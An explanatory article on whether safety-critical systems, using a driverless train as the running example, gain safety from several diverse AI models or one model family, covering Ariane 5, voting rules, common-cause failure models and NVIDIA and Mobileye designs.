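# Diversity versus commonality of AI systems in safety-critical deployment

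## Several models or one family

An organisation that puts AI in control of safety-critical equipment, such as a train's brakes or a reactor's shutdown system, can run several models from different developers side by side, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Or it can use a single family of models and concentrate all its testing and checking there. Engineers faced the same choice with conventional software decades earlier, and some of what they know comes from accidents in which a backup failed together with the system it backed up.

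### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, veered off course about 37 seconds after engine ignition began, broke up and exploded. The launcher carried two inertial reference systems, which measure attitude and movement and send the data to the main computer. One was active and the other was a backup. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two had identical hardware and software.

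The standby unit failed first. One of its routines tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit integer. The number was too large to fit, so the conversion raised an error and the unit shut its processor down, as its specification required. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason. Its last output was a diagnostic bit pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer then swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the aerodynamic loads broke the launcher apart.

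The routine served no purpose at that moment, because it was meant to align the unit before lift-off. On the older Ariane 4, engineers had let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that a countdown could resume quickly after a late hold, a feature they needed once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it. The project kept the routine "for commonality reasons", and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board presumed this was because nobody thought it wise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. The number could never grow too large on an Ariane 4 trajectory, but Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

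The designers had included the standby unit to guard against random hardware failures, such as a component wearing out. Two identical components seldom wear out at the same moment, so a spare helps. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, explain that identical copies of a program offer no such protection when they receive identical inputs, because whatever makes one copy fail also makes the other fail. The same is true of trained models, since two copies that receive the same image give the same answer unless randomness is deliberately added.

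A second unit with different software might have saved the Ariane 5 launcher, but its supplier would have worked from the same specification. The project partners had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of that document, which also required a shutdown on any error. The second supplier's programmers might or might not have guarded the fatal conversion; the original team identified seven variables at risk and guarded four. Nobody ran the units through the new trajectory on the ground, and engineers replaced them with software stand-ins in the full-flight simulations. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault.

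The Board made fourteen recommendations. It did not call for a second reference system of a different design in any of them, though in one it asked in general terms for "backup capabilities". ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's public response, lists similar corrective measures: switching the routine off after lift-off, no longer shutting the processor down on an error, and testing real units on realistic trajectories. Although the accident is evidence against relying on identical backups, the people responsible responded by improving the assurance of one design.

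### The terms, with a train as the example

To illustrate the vocabulary, suppose a driverless train has an obstacle detector, a trained model that watches the track ahead and applies the emergency brake. Suppose also that it misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 and brakes wrongly on 1 clear track section in 10,000.

A *demand* is an occasion that calls for the safety function, here an obstacle on the track. A *dangerous failure* is a failure to act on a demand, so the detector has a dangerous failure on 1 demand in 1,000. A *spurious action* is action without a demand, such as braking on a clear track. The dangerous failure rate is measured per obstacle and the spurious action rate per clear section. Clear sections far outnumber obstacles on any working railway, so passengers would experience spurious braking much more often than a missed obstacle.

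Engineers sometimes class spurious actions as harmless. The international functional-safety standard, as reproduced in Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology*, counts spurious operation that puts the equipment into a safe state as a "safe failure". This is roughly right for a train, although standing passengers may fall and stopping in a tunnel creates other problems. A launcher in flight has no safe state to stop in, and the decision to stop the processor destroyed Ariane 5.

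A *channel* is one complete path from input to decision. The train as described has one channel, and adding a second model that can also signal for the brake would give it two. A system with more than one channel needs a rule for combining their decisions. Under *one-out-of-two*, the train brakes if either channel signals for it. Under *two-out-of-two*, it brakes only if both do, and under *two-out-of-three*, if at least two of three do.

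*Diversity* is deliberate difference between channels that do the same job, whether in data, sensor, architecture, developer or method. The 2014 entry for *diversity* in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, includes its purpose in the definition, which is to defend against failures with a common cause. The glossary of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, does the same. This purpose is useful for a buyer of AI to keep in mind, because two models from different suppliers give very little protection if they have the same blind spots. *Commonality* is the use of the same model, component or assurance process in several places. A *model family* is a set of models that share a developer, base model or training lineage, and are therefore likely to share faults. *Consolidation* is a move from several model families to fewer, with shared assurance.

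A *common-mode failure* is the failure of two or more channels on the same occasion from a shared cause. Many regulators call this a common-cause failure. The IAEA reserves "common mode" for cases where the items also fail in the same way. That definition is too narrow for the train, because dirt on a lens could blind one model and crash the other, and both would miss the obstacle despite failing in different ways.

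A survey by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, for the nuclear industry describes how such a failure happens. A fault lies undetected in several channels, and then some event triggers it in all of them before anyone has time to make a repair. On Ariane 5, the fault was the unguarded conversion and the trigger was the launcher's horizontal velocity. Designers can try to give the channels different faults, or try to ensure that no single event triggers the same fault in all of them at once.

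Two quantities describe how often channels fail together. The *beta factor* is the share of a channel's failures that an analyst assumes will also affect the other channels. The *all-wrong rate* is the share of test cases that every model in a set gets wrong.

The train's operator will have to defend its choice in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The UK Ministry of Defence's glossary entry *Safety Case* requires this argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) includes the word "acceptably", which matters because no detector catches everything. An operator with one detector has to argue that 1 miss in 1,000 is low enough for its railway, or that other protections compensate for the misses. If it uses two detectors, it also has to argue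 that they will seldom miss the same obstacle.

### What two channels can share

Two detectors from different developers may still have a great deal in common. The faults in this table are as fictitious as the train.

| Shared layer | How one fault reaches both detectors |
| --- | --- |
| Specification | The list of obstacles has no fallen trees on it, so neither developer trains for them |
| Training data | Both developers bought the same footage, with no snow at night in it |
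| Sensors | Both models take their images from one camera, and its window fogs |
| Base model | Both developers adapted the same general vision model, blind spots included |
| Hardware | Both models run on processors from one batch that overheats |
| Tests | One test set serves both models and contains no tunnels |
| Assessors | One team reviews both models and makes the same wrong assumption twice |

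Both units on Ariane 5 had the same specification, software, missing tests and reviewers. Redundant computers can also share a hardware fault. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has two types of flight control computer from different manufacturers, with different processors and software. Ashmore and colleagues recount an incident in which the air conditioning failed on an aircraft whose computers of one type came from a batch with a component that did not fully meet its temperature range. The aircraft lost both computers of that type, and the other type, which the designers had given different hardware, took over.

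Sensors are hard to make independent. Two working air-data sensors on one aircraft sample the same air, as Ashmore and colleagues point out, so the programs that use them receive nearly the same readings. Similarly, fog would affect both cameras on the front of a train.

Separately built systems can also become less independent when their developers, or the systems themselves, communicate. During an earlier Boeing project that led to the 777's flight controls, separate teams wrote software to the same requirements. They had to ask so many questions about those requirements that, according to a Boeing engineer cited by Ashmore and colleagues, the process irreparably compromised their independence. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in groups of software agents built on language models, a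 "conformity bias" in which the agents reinforce one another's errors instead of evaluating independently. Two detectors that share their conclusions before voting are likewise only partly independent.

The US nuclear regulator's guidance, as Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes it, sorts diversity into six kinds: design, equipment, functional, human, software and signal. It has no separate entry for training data or for a base model, layers that came with trained models. An operator could therefore satisfy every item on the older list and still buy two models derived from the same network.

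### Inside one system and across a fleet

People use the word diversity for two arrangements that protect against different things.

Suppose the operator runs 100 trains and buys detectors from two families, A and B, each of which misses 1 obstacle in 1,000. If it fits both to every train, B may detect an obstacle that A misses, and under a one-out-of-two rule either detector can stop the train. This is diversity inside a system, and it can mask an error at the moment the error occurs.

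Or the operator could fit A to 50 trains and B to the other 50. If the first heavy snow of the winter then disables every copy of A, 50 trains lose their detector, rather than all 100 as in a fleet with A alone. Diversity across a fleet thus limits how many units fail at once, but it doesn't make any one train safer. Each train's detector still misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, because the other model, which might have detected the obstacle, is on a different train.

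An operator can have either arrangement without the other. If all 100 trains run both A and B, each train has a second model to check the first, but any weakness the models share is present on every train. In a mixed fleet, where each train runs only one model, no train has that check. The nuclear industry separates the two questions in its risk models. Staff at the US regulator, the NRC, treat groups of similar components that could fail together as one modelling topic and common-cause failure across reactor units as another. In AI, "we use several models" is often used for both arrangements, so a safety case that relies on the claim has to specify which one it refers to.

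### The case for each side

The argument for using several models is that copies of one model share the same faults. Rare conditions can expose faults that testing and long service have not. In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously at touchdown, disabling the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had been used for more than 8.7 million flight cycles with no other known case of this kind, according to Ashmore and colleagues. At NATS, which runs air traffic control in the UK, a latent fault shut down a primary server, then the secondary server, which ran the same software. The outage affected up to 230,000 passengers. More copies of the same software would not have helped in either case. Two separate teams are unlikely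 to make identical design errors, so US nuclear rules require diversity in protection systems "to the extent practical". Reid and colleagues describe a similar risk for language models, which they call "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. They present it as a failure mode for organisations to look for, rather than reporting how often it happens.

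Those who favor one family accept all of this but question whether a second model is worth the money. It must be developed and assured separately, and it does not correct a wrong requirement. Nobody can say in advance how much protection it gives. The civil aviation software standard treats dissimilar programs as an extra precaution because their degree of difference is not usually measurable, and Airbus, which did build dissimilar computers, did not relax its quality effort on any of them. Ashmore and colleagues conclude from the aircraft record that design diversity "cannot be relied upon" as a protection against common-mode failure in software. Oak Ridge National Laboratory also warns that applying separation across the board can produce an extremely complicated and potentially unreliable system. On this view, the money is better spent on one thorough assurance process, and a proper ground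 test would have caught the Ariane fault. With any diverse system, someone must also decide beforehand which model a train obeys when two disagree about what is on the track. A single family spares the operator this problem. A train can at least stop when in doubt, although this causes more wrong stops, but an aircraft on its final approach does not have that option.

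## Deciding how the models' outputs are combined

Suppose the train's operator buys a second obstacle detector from a different developer and fits both to every train. As before, each detector misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 and brakes wrongly on 1 clear section in 10,000. The operator still has to decide what the train does when only one detector signals for the brake. That choice can make missed obstacles a thousand times rarer than with one detector, or twice as common.

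### Three voting rules

Under one-out-of-two, the system misses an obstacle only if both detectors miss it. If their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, the probability that both miss is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000. Wrong braking becomes more frequent, because either detector can stop the train on a clear track. The two rates add up to about 2 in 10,000.

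Two-out-of-two has the opposite effect. The train misses an obstacle if either detector misses it, which happens about 2 times in 1,000, and brakes wrongly only if both detectors report an obstacle on the same clear section, which happens 1 time in 100,000,000.

Two-out-of-three voting needs a third detector, which we assume is as good as the other two. The train misses an obstacle when at least two of the three detectors miss it. There are three possible pairs, so the miss rate is about 3 in 1,000,000. By the same reasoning, the rate of wrong braking falls to about 3 in 100,000,000.

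All of this assumes that the detectors' errors are independent. At the other extreme, the detectors make errors on exactly the same inputs, so every vote is unanimous and the train performs as if it had one detector, whichever voting rule it uses.

| Rule | Missed obstacles, independent errors | Missed obstacles, identical errors | Wrong braking, independent errors | Wrong braking, identical errors |
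| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One detector | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One-out-of-two | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two-out-of-two | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two-out-of-three | 3 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

On a hypothetical railway with 1,000 obstacles and 10 million clear sections a year, a single detector misses 1 obstacle and causes 1,000 wrong stops a year. Suppose a second detector has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's. If the train stops when either detector reports an obstacle (one-out-of-two), the pair misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 years but causes 2,000 wrong stops a year. If it stops only when both do (two-out-of-two), the pair misses 2 obstacles a year and causes 1 wrong stop in ten years.

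Real pairs usually lie between the two extremes. One-out-of-two can never miss more obstacles than either detector alone, so an operator that overestimates the independence of its detectors loses only the benefit it hoped for, though it still has the extra stops. A two-out-of-three vote can miss more obstacles than a single detector. If misses always came in pairs, with a different pair of detectors failing each time, the train would miss 1.5 obstacles in 1,000.

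Automotive IQ's *The first level-3 automated vehicle is on the road* calls the arrangement that needs only one working channel the "safest" and the one that needs every channel the "least safe". These labels fit the train, where the danger is missing an obstacle. They would be wrong for a system that can shut down an aircraft engine in flight, because the danger there is an unneeded shutdown, and requiring both channels to agree (two-out-of-two) protects against it.

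The third detector mainly reduces wrong stops. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) makes a similar comparison for separately written programs. Let *p* be the probability that a program has no faults. If three programs decide by majority vote, at least two are fault-free with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). A pair that shuts the system down on any disagreement is unsafe only if both programs are faulty, which has probability (1 − *p*)². At *p* = 0.5, the triple is safe with probability 0.50 and the pair with probability 0.75. At *p* = 0.9, the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.99. The triple's risk is up to three times the pair's, the same factor as in the table. Bishop's calculation applies only loosely to trained models, because a detector that misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 is never fault-free.

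### A checker or a fallback

The two channels don't have to be equally capable. The operator could keep one capable model and add a simpler checker, perhaps a radar program that requests braking whenever something large and solid lies between the rails. The main advantage of this design is that engineers can analyse a simple program more completely than a large trained model.

The checker's effect on safety depends on what it is allowed to do. If it can only add braking, the pair is a one-out-of-two system. If it can only cancel braking that the main model has requested, the pair is a two-out-of-two system, and misses become more common. Even a crude checker helps if it can only add braking. If it misses 1 obstacle in 100, independently of the main model, the train's misses fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. But if it also brakes wrongly on 1 clear section in 1,000, wrong stops rise from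 1 to about 11 in 10,000. The operator will then come under pressure to let the main model overrule the checker, which would remove that protection.

A checker for steering is harder to design, because rejecting the main model's plan leaves the car without one. Voting is also awkward, because three estimates of where a lane runs will nearly always differ slightly, leaving no exact majority. Averaging can be worse, because if one plan passes a stopped lorry on the left and another passes it on the right, the averaged path hits the lorry.

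Mobileye, a developer of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposes a rule for such cases called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The primary system estimates where the lane is, and the guardian checks whether that estimate is valid. If it passes, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the estimate from a third system, the fallback. According to Mobileye's theorem for this rule, if each system fails with probability at most ε and the failures are independent, the combined error is of order ε², as with a majority vote.

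The result is easy to check by counting the ways to get a wrong answer:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it.
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too.
- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong.

If every system fails with probability exactly ε, these add up to 3ε² − 2ε³, the two-out-of-three figure. If ε is 1 in 1,000, the car gets the lane wrong about 3 times in 1,000,000.

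The independence condition applies to all three pairs of systems. If any two always fail together, the combined error goes back to ε, however good the third is. A guardian that fails on the same inputs as the primary approves the primary's wrong lane, while one that fails on the same inputs as the fallback rejects a correct lane and hands control to the fallback when the fallback is wrong.

### Faults, delay and disagreement

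The table leaves out the component that combines the outputs, usually called the voter. Suppose a voter fails to pass on a braking request once in 100,000 demands. A one-out-of-two train with independent detectors would then miss about 11 obstacles in 1,000,000, and the voter would cause 10 of those misses. More diverse detectors would barely change the total. A voter therefore has to be much more reliable than the channels it combines, which in practice means keeping it very simple.

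Sometimes the designer doesn't need a component to combine the outputs. Bishop describes the protection system of the CANDU nuclear reactor, in which two different computer systems trigger separate shutdown mechanisms, so nothing has to compare their outputs. A train could use a similar design if each detector had its own valve on the brake pipe. This works only for the one-out-of-two rule, because the other rules require a comparison.

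The voter also has to handle a channel that produces no answer, or a meaningless one. On Ariane 5, the main computer processed a diagnostic pattern from a failed unit as flight data. On the train, the designer could treat a missing answer from a detector as a request to brake, which is safe but stops the train every time a detector restarts. Treating a missing answer as a report of clear track avoids those stops but leaves the train with one working detector, possibly without anyone noticing.

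The voting rule also affects how soon a train can brake. With one-out-of-two voting, it can brake as soon as the faster detector responds, but with two-out-of-two voting it has to wait for the slower one. At 30 metres per second, a train travels 15 metres during a half-second wait.

Disagreement is hardest to handle in a system with no safe state, such as an aircraft in flight. Bishop describes how Airbus pairs computers that run different software. One computer in each pair monitors the other, and if their outputs differ by more than a set margin, the pair shuts itself down. Another pair, with a different mix of software, takes over its functions. Nobody has to work out which computer was right, but the aircraft needs several pairs, and it loses a healthy computer each time a faulty one causes a shutdown.

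A car falls between the train and the aircraft. It can stop, but braking hard on a motorway because of a false alarm can cause a rear-end collision.

### Correct programs that disagree

In N-version programming, several teams separately write programs for the same task, and the system combines their results. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) showed in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* that these programs can produce completely different outputs even when all of them are correct, so disagreement doesn't always mean that a channel has failed.

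Correct programs can disagree when they compare a calculated number with a threshold. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so two programs that calculate the same quantity by different methods can get results that differ in the last digits. Suppose both of the train's detectors estimate the distance to an obstacle and brake when it falls below 800 metres. If one calculates 799.99 metres and the other 800.01, only the first brakes, although both estimates are well within any reasonable tolerance. Brilliant and colleagues proved that nobody can guarantee consistent results in such comparisons, so a voting system may fail to reach agreement even though none of its programs has failed. Adding a margin around the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because two results can fall on opposite sides of the margin's edge.

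The disagreement is harmless for an approaching train, because a moment later the obstacle is closer and both detectors signal for braking. Bishop similarly argues that when a reactor is in a borderline condition for shutdown, either decision is acceptable and the only effect is a short delay until conditions change. Steering and similar continuous control tasks also tend to correct small differences, because each program keeps receiving new measurements of what the machine is doing.

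The problem is more serious when several correct answers exclude one another. Bishop's example is a railway junction where two trains approach and the control system has to hold one of them. One program might decide to hold train A and let B pass, while the other decides to hold B and let A pass. Both decisions are safe. But if the system votes on each signal separately and requires two votes to hold a train, it holds neither, and both enter the junction. With a one-vote rule, both trains stop and wait. The system therefore has to choose one program's complete set of outputs instead of combining votes on individual signals. Bishop adds that real junction controls mostly avoid the numerical form of the problem, because they work with binary facts such as whether a signal is on or off.

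The usual remedy is to make the programs compare intermediate values before each important decision and continue from an agreed value. This restricts the programmers, whose programs must all calculate the same intermediate quantities at the same points, and Bishop warns that it could reduce the diversity that justified the separate programs. The remedy is also difficult to apply to a model that maps camera images directly to a braking decision, since it may contain no intermediate quantity that corresponds to anything in the other model.

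The problem is probably worse for trained models. A detector typically produces a score between 0 and 1 and acts when the score is above a cut-off. Two good detectors may score a plastic bag on the track at 0.4 and 0.6, a gap far larger than a rounding error. An operator that counts every disagreement between its detectors as a failure of one of them will overestimate how often they fail.

### Two models or two cameras

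So far the second channel has been a second model, but the operator could instead give the same model a second camera, or add both a second model and a second camera. Machida works out the error rate of each arrangement in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*.

His formulas use two measures of overlap. The first, α, takes the images that the model with fewer errors gets wrong and measures the share that the other model also gets wrong. The second, β, is the probability that a model gets a second image of a scene wrong, given that it got the first one wrong. Low values of both are good.

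In Machida's numerical example, each model is wrong on 20% of images, a figure he chose for illustration. The table uses α = 0.5 and β = 0.4 from the same example.

| Design | On the train | Share of cases with both channels wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two models, one input | Two detectors share a camera | 0.5 × 20% = 10% |
| One model, two inputs | Two copies of one detector, each with its own camera | 0.4 × 20% = 8% |
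| Two models, two inputs | Two detectors, each with its own camera | 5.5% |

The last figure takes a little more work. Suppose the first model has failed on the first image. The second model can then fail on the second image in two ways. The second image may also be one that would defeat the first model (probability 0.4), and the second model may share that weakness (0.5), which gives 0.2. Or the second image may be one that the first model would get right (0.6), and the second model may fail on it anyway (0.125), which gives 0.075. The sum is 0.275, and 20% of that is 5.5%. (A condensed formula in the same paper gives 6%, although it does not follow exactly from the longer derivation.)

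Using different models on different images is best here, but not always. If α falls below 0.2, the overlap that two independent models would have, two models do better on the same image than on separate images. Models that share almost no blind spots will rarely both fail on the same image, but with separate images, each may happen to receive one that it fails on.

The second design is cheap because a second camera needs no second model, and Machida notes that preparing and maintaining different models is often very expensive. The Laboratory for System Dependability's *N-version Machine Learning System* reports a small test of this idea by his group. Of 980 images of handwritten digits, three different models all misclassified the same two, while a single network misclassified every altered version of one. But rotating an image of a digit is very different from mounting a second camera on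 a train, so the result may not carry over.

In Machida's two-channel formulas, the system fails only when both channels are wrong, which presumes that one correct answer is enough. This holds for the train under a one-out-of-two rule, because braking is the cautious choice whenever the detectors disagree. In tasks with no cautious choice, such as lane finding, a correct answer from one channel is useless unless the system can tell which channel is right. Machida's three-model designs use a majority vote, which brings back the factor of three and the other complications of voting.

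### NVIDIA's two driving systems

The chip company NVIDIA and the carmaker Mercedes-Benz have built a main model and a fallback into a production car, the Mercedes-Benz CLA. The car can steer, accelerate and brake by itself, but The Information notes that a human driver must be ready to take over at any moment. Engineers call this level 2 automation.

In a January 2026 keynote, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a car with two driving systems. The main one is Alpamayo, a model trained "end to end", from camera images to control of the car. Huang said that "nobody knows until you drive it forever that it's going to be perfectly safe", so NVIDIA also runs a classical system designed to be fully traceable, which took six or seven years to develop. A "policy and safety evaluator" chooses between them. Alpamayo drives when the evaluator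 is confident that it can handle the situation. Otherwise, the classical system, which Huang called simpler and safer, takes control.

A product brief for Halos, NVIDIA's overall safety system, contains a diagram with the same logic (NVIDIA, 2025). It shows an end-to-end model, a modular system with separate steps for perception, prediction and planning, and a set of safety guardrails. The car's controls receive either a "Validated E2E Plan" or a "Fallback Plan". The diagram covers Halos in general rather than the CLA, but together with Huang's account it shows that the trained model drives by default and the classical system drives when a check fails.

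Most of the details that would determine how safe this is are missing. Huang gave no threshold for the evaluator's confidence and did not explain what it measures. When NVIDIA announced the CLA's software, it said the classical system runs in parallel and adds "redundancy and safety guardrails", but not which system prevails if the two disagree while the evaluator is satisfied. A later NVIDIA article lists automatic emergency braking among the rule-based functions that act as guardrails for AI. The company doesn't say there whether emergency braking overrides Alpamayo, though that would be natural.

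In Mobileye's terms, Alpamayo is the primary, the evaluator is the guardian and the classical system is the fallback. If the evaluator relies on Alpamayo's own confidence estimate, it will leave Alpamayo in control whenever the model is confidently wrong. If it relies on the classical system's perception, it may reject a good plan when the classical system is mistaken. Either dependence would remove much of the benefit of having three parts, and Huang's description is compatible with both.

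Huang presented Alpamayo's ability to reason as the answer to rare and unfamiliar situations on the road. Yet those are presumably the situations in which the evaluator is most likely to have low confidence and hand the car to the simpler, classical system. That system may well handle them more cautiously, for example by slowing down, but an independent error rate measured in ordinary traffic would be weak evidence of how it performs in them.

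In the CLA, the human driver is the last fallback. NVIDIA explains in its safety report that a level 2 system must detect failures and return control to the driver, while a level 3 or 4 system must keep operating safely until it reaches a "minimal-risk condition", such as a safe stop. The same pair of driving systems would therefore need a stronger safety argument in a robotaxi, which has no driver to take over.

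### Mobileye's two sets of sensors

Mobileye divides its systems mainly by sensor. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, the company built one development car that drives only on cameras and another that drives only on radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A production car combines the two systems, with the camera system as the backbone and the radar-lidar system added for safety. Each system builds its own picture of the surroundings, and Mobileye describes them as backups to each other. In most other self-driving cars, the sensors complement one another in building a single picture.

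In Machida's terms, this design uses two models on two inputs. If low sun blinds the cameras, the radar and lidar still work, a  protection that a second model on the same cameras could not provide. The system still needs a rule for resolving disagreements. Splitting the sensors between two systems does not provide one by itself, because Primary-Guardian-Fallback requires three. Mobileye at least publishes a rule and the assumption behind it, so outsiders have something to test.

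Mobileye also claims, in *AV safety demands true redundancy*, that validating the two systems separately can reduce the driving data needed from millions of hours to tens of thousands. Such a claim relies on the multiplication in the first table. If each system fails in 1 hour out of 10,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100,000,000 hours. Tens of thousands of hours of data can support the 1-in-10,000 failure rate for each system, but they can't show that the failures are independent, which the saving depends on.

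In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Mobileye's leaders Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) require a self-driving system to go at least as long between failures, on average, as human drivers, and also to eliminate "unreasonable risk". A car that gets only 3 decisions in 1,000,000 wrong could meet the first requirement and still fail every time it encounters an overturned lorry.

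## Calculating how often the models fail together

If two detectors have independent errors and the same miss rate *p*, the one-out-of-two rule gives a joint miss rate of *p*², or 1 in 1,000,000 on the example train. Multiplying the separate rates avoids testing the pair directly, which takes much longer. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,600 demands without a failure, and that 1 in 10,000 requires ten times as many. By the same reasoning, an operator would have to stage 4.6 million obstacles to demonstrate a joint miss rate of 1 in 1,000,000. Testing each detector separately takes far fewer, but it cannot show that the errors are independent.

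### The beta factor

The simplest correction to *p*² treats a share β of each detector's misses, the beta factor, as common to both detectors and the rest as independent. The joint miss rate is then

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

With β = 10% and *p* = 1 in 1,000, the first term is 1 in 10,000 and the second is less than 1 in 1,000,000. The second detector therefore makes missed obstacles ten times rarer, whereas it would make them a thousand times rarer if the detectors failed independently. Nearly all the remaining misses come from the shared causes, so the operator would gain almost nothing by reducing the separate failures further.

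In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (1996), Bev Littlewood, a reliability researcher at City University in London and the first of the three authors above, discusses where values of β come from. He cites a 1981 UK study of redundant hardware whose authors claimed to have some data for values between 0.07 and 0.4. On the train, the pair would be 14 times better than one detector if β were 0.07, and 2.5 times better if it were 0.4. The 1981 study also considers a two-out-of-three system that must fail on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000. Each channel could fail on 18 demands in 1,000 if the channels were independent, but on only about 5 with a realistic allowance for common failures.

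These values describe hardware, so an analyst who applies them to trained models is guessing. The formula also gives no way to calculate β from what the two developers did.

The value of β may also change as the detectors improve. Suppose more training reduces each detector's misses from 10 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, but removes none of the 1 in 10,000 that both share. Each detector now misses one-fifth as many cases, but the pair is hardly any safer, because β has risen from 10% to 50%. An analyst who kept the old 10% would estimate 2 joint misses in 100,000 when the real figure is 10. Littlewood describes this as the worst case. Improvements may instead remove shared and separate faults at the same rate, and he found little hard evidence either way.

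### Inputs that are hard for everyone

The beta factor assumes a shared cause without explaining it. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains how programs can fail together even when their developers never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others, and most developers will tend to get the hard ones wrong.

Imagine all the detectors that developers might produce for this railway. The difficulty of an obstacle *x*, written θ(*x*), is the share of those detectors that would miss it. A person in an orange jacket at noon might have a difficulty close to zero, and a grey boulder in fog a much higher one. Buying a detector amounts to drawing one at random from this population. The joint miss rate then takes four steps:

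1. One randomly drawn detector misses obstacle *x* with probability θ(*x*). Averaged over all the obstacles the train meets, this gives *p*.
2. Two detectors, drawn separately, both miss obstacle *x* with probability θ(*x*) × θ(*x*) = θ(*x*)².
3. The joint miss rate is therefore the average of θ² over all obstacles.
4. The variance of θ, a measure of how much difficulty differs between obstacles, is by definition the average of θ² minus the square of the average of θ. The joint miss rate is therefore *p*² + Var(θ).

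A variance is never negative, so pairs drawn in this way fail together, on average, at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every obstacle is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee emphasise that the gap depends on how much difficulty varies between obstacles rather than on its general level, so a very low average miss rate is no evidence of independence.

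Suppose 1% of obstacles have θ = 0.09 and the other 99% have θ = 0.0001. One detector misses 0.01 × 0.09 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.001 of all obstacles, as before. Two detectors both miss 0.01 × 0.09² + 0.99 × 0.0001², or about 0.00008. The developers worked on the same railway but shared nothing else, yet their detectors fail together about 80 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

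A miss by the first detector is evidence that the obstacle is hard to detect. Hard obstacles are 1% of the total but account for 90% of the misses, so once the first detector has missed an obstacle, the second detector's chance of missing it rises from 0.1% to about 8%.

Difficulty can be spread in many ways that leave the single detector's miss rate at about 1 in 1,000:

| How difficulty is spread | Joint misses per million obstacles |
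| --- | --- |
| Every obstacle has θ = 0.001 | 1 |
| 1% have θ = 0.09, the rest 0.0001 | 81 |
| 0.2% have θ = 0.5, the rest 0 | 500 |
| 0.1% have θ = 1, the rest 0 | 1,000 |

Tests of one detector cannot distinguish between these rows. In the last row, one obstacle in a thousand is missed by every detector anyone could build, so adding a second detector does not reduce the number of missed obstacles.

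Difficulty can also come from the structure of the system. Suppose each channel brakes if its detector detects an obstacle or if the signalling system reports one, and the signalling reports nine obstacles in ten. A detector's miss then matters only for the remaining tenth, which is the same for both channels. If each detector misses a share *q* of obstacles, independently of the other and of the signalling, each channel fails on *q*/10 of all obstacles. Both fail on *q*²/10, which is ten times the product of their failure rates. Bishop derived this effect for programs that combine several conditions with a logical OR, after finding unexplained joint failures in two reactor-protection programs.

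### The average pair and the pair on the train

Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives the average probability of failing together over all the pairs an operator might have bought. The pair it did buy may be much better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the model with four possible programs and five possible demands. A randomly drawn program fails on 0.58% of demands, and both programs in a randomly drawn pair fail on 0.37%. If the programs failed independently, that second figure would be 0.003%. But two of the four programs fail on exactly the same demands, so pairing them is no more reliable than using either one alone. Two others never fail on the same demand.

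The model also assumes that the developers work separately. If both bought the same footage, which shows no snow at night, the probability that their detectors miss the same obstacle may exceed *p*² + Var(θ). Littlewood and colleagues call this strict separation a strong condition that supporters of diversity might regard as unattainable.

The variance is also hard to measure, because estimating θ for even one demand takes many separately developed programs. This is somewhat easier with trained models, since a buyer can run dozens of them on the same footage and count how many miss each obstacle. The counts give a rough estimate of θ for this population, but if many of the models descend from a few base models, they are not independent samples, and the estimate is less reliable than one from the same number of independently developed models.

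The result also depends on which obstacles the train meets. If a hard winter raises the share of difficult obstacles from 1% to 5%, one detector's miss rate rises to about 4.6 in 1,000 and the joint miss rate to about 4 in 10,000, which is five times what an estimate made in summer would give.

### Channels with different hard inputs

In the Eckhardt–Lee model, both detectors come from the same population, so the same obstacles are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller removed this restriction in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) by considering teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes. The train's detectors could differ in their sensors or training data.

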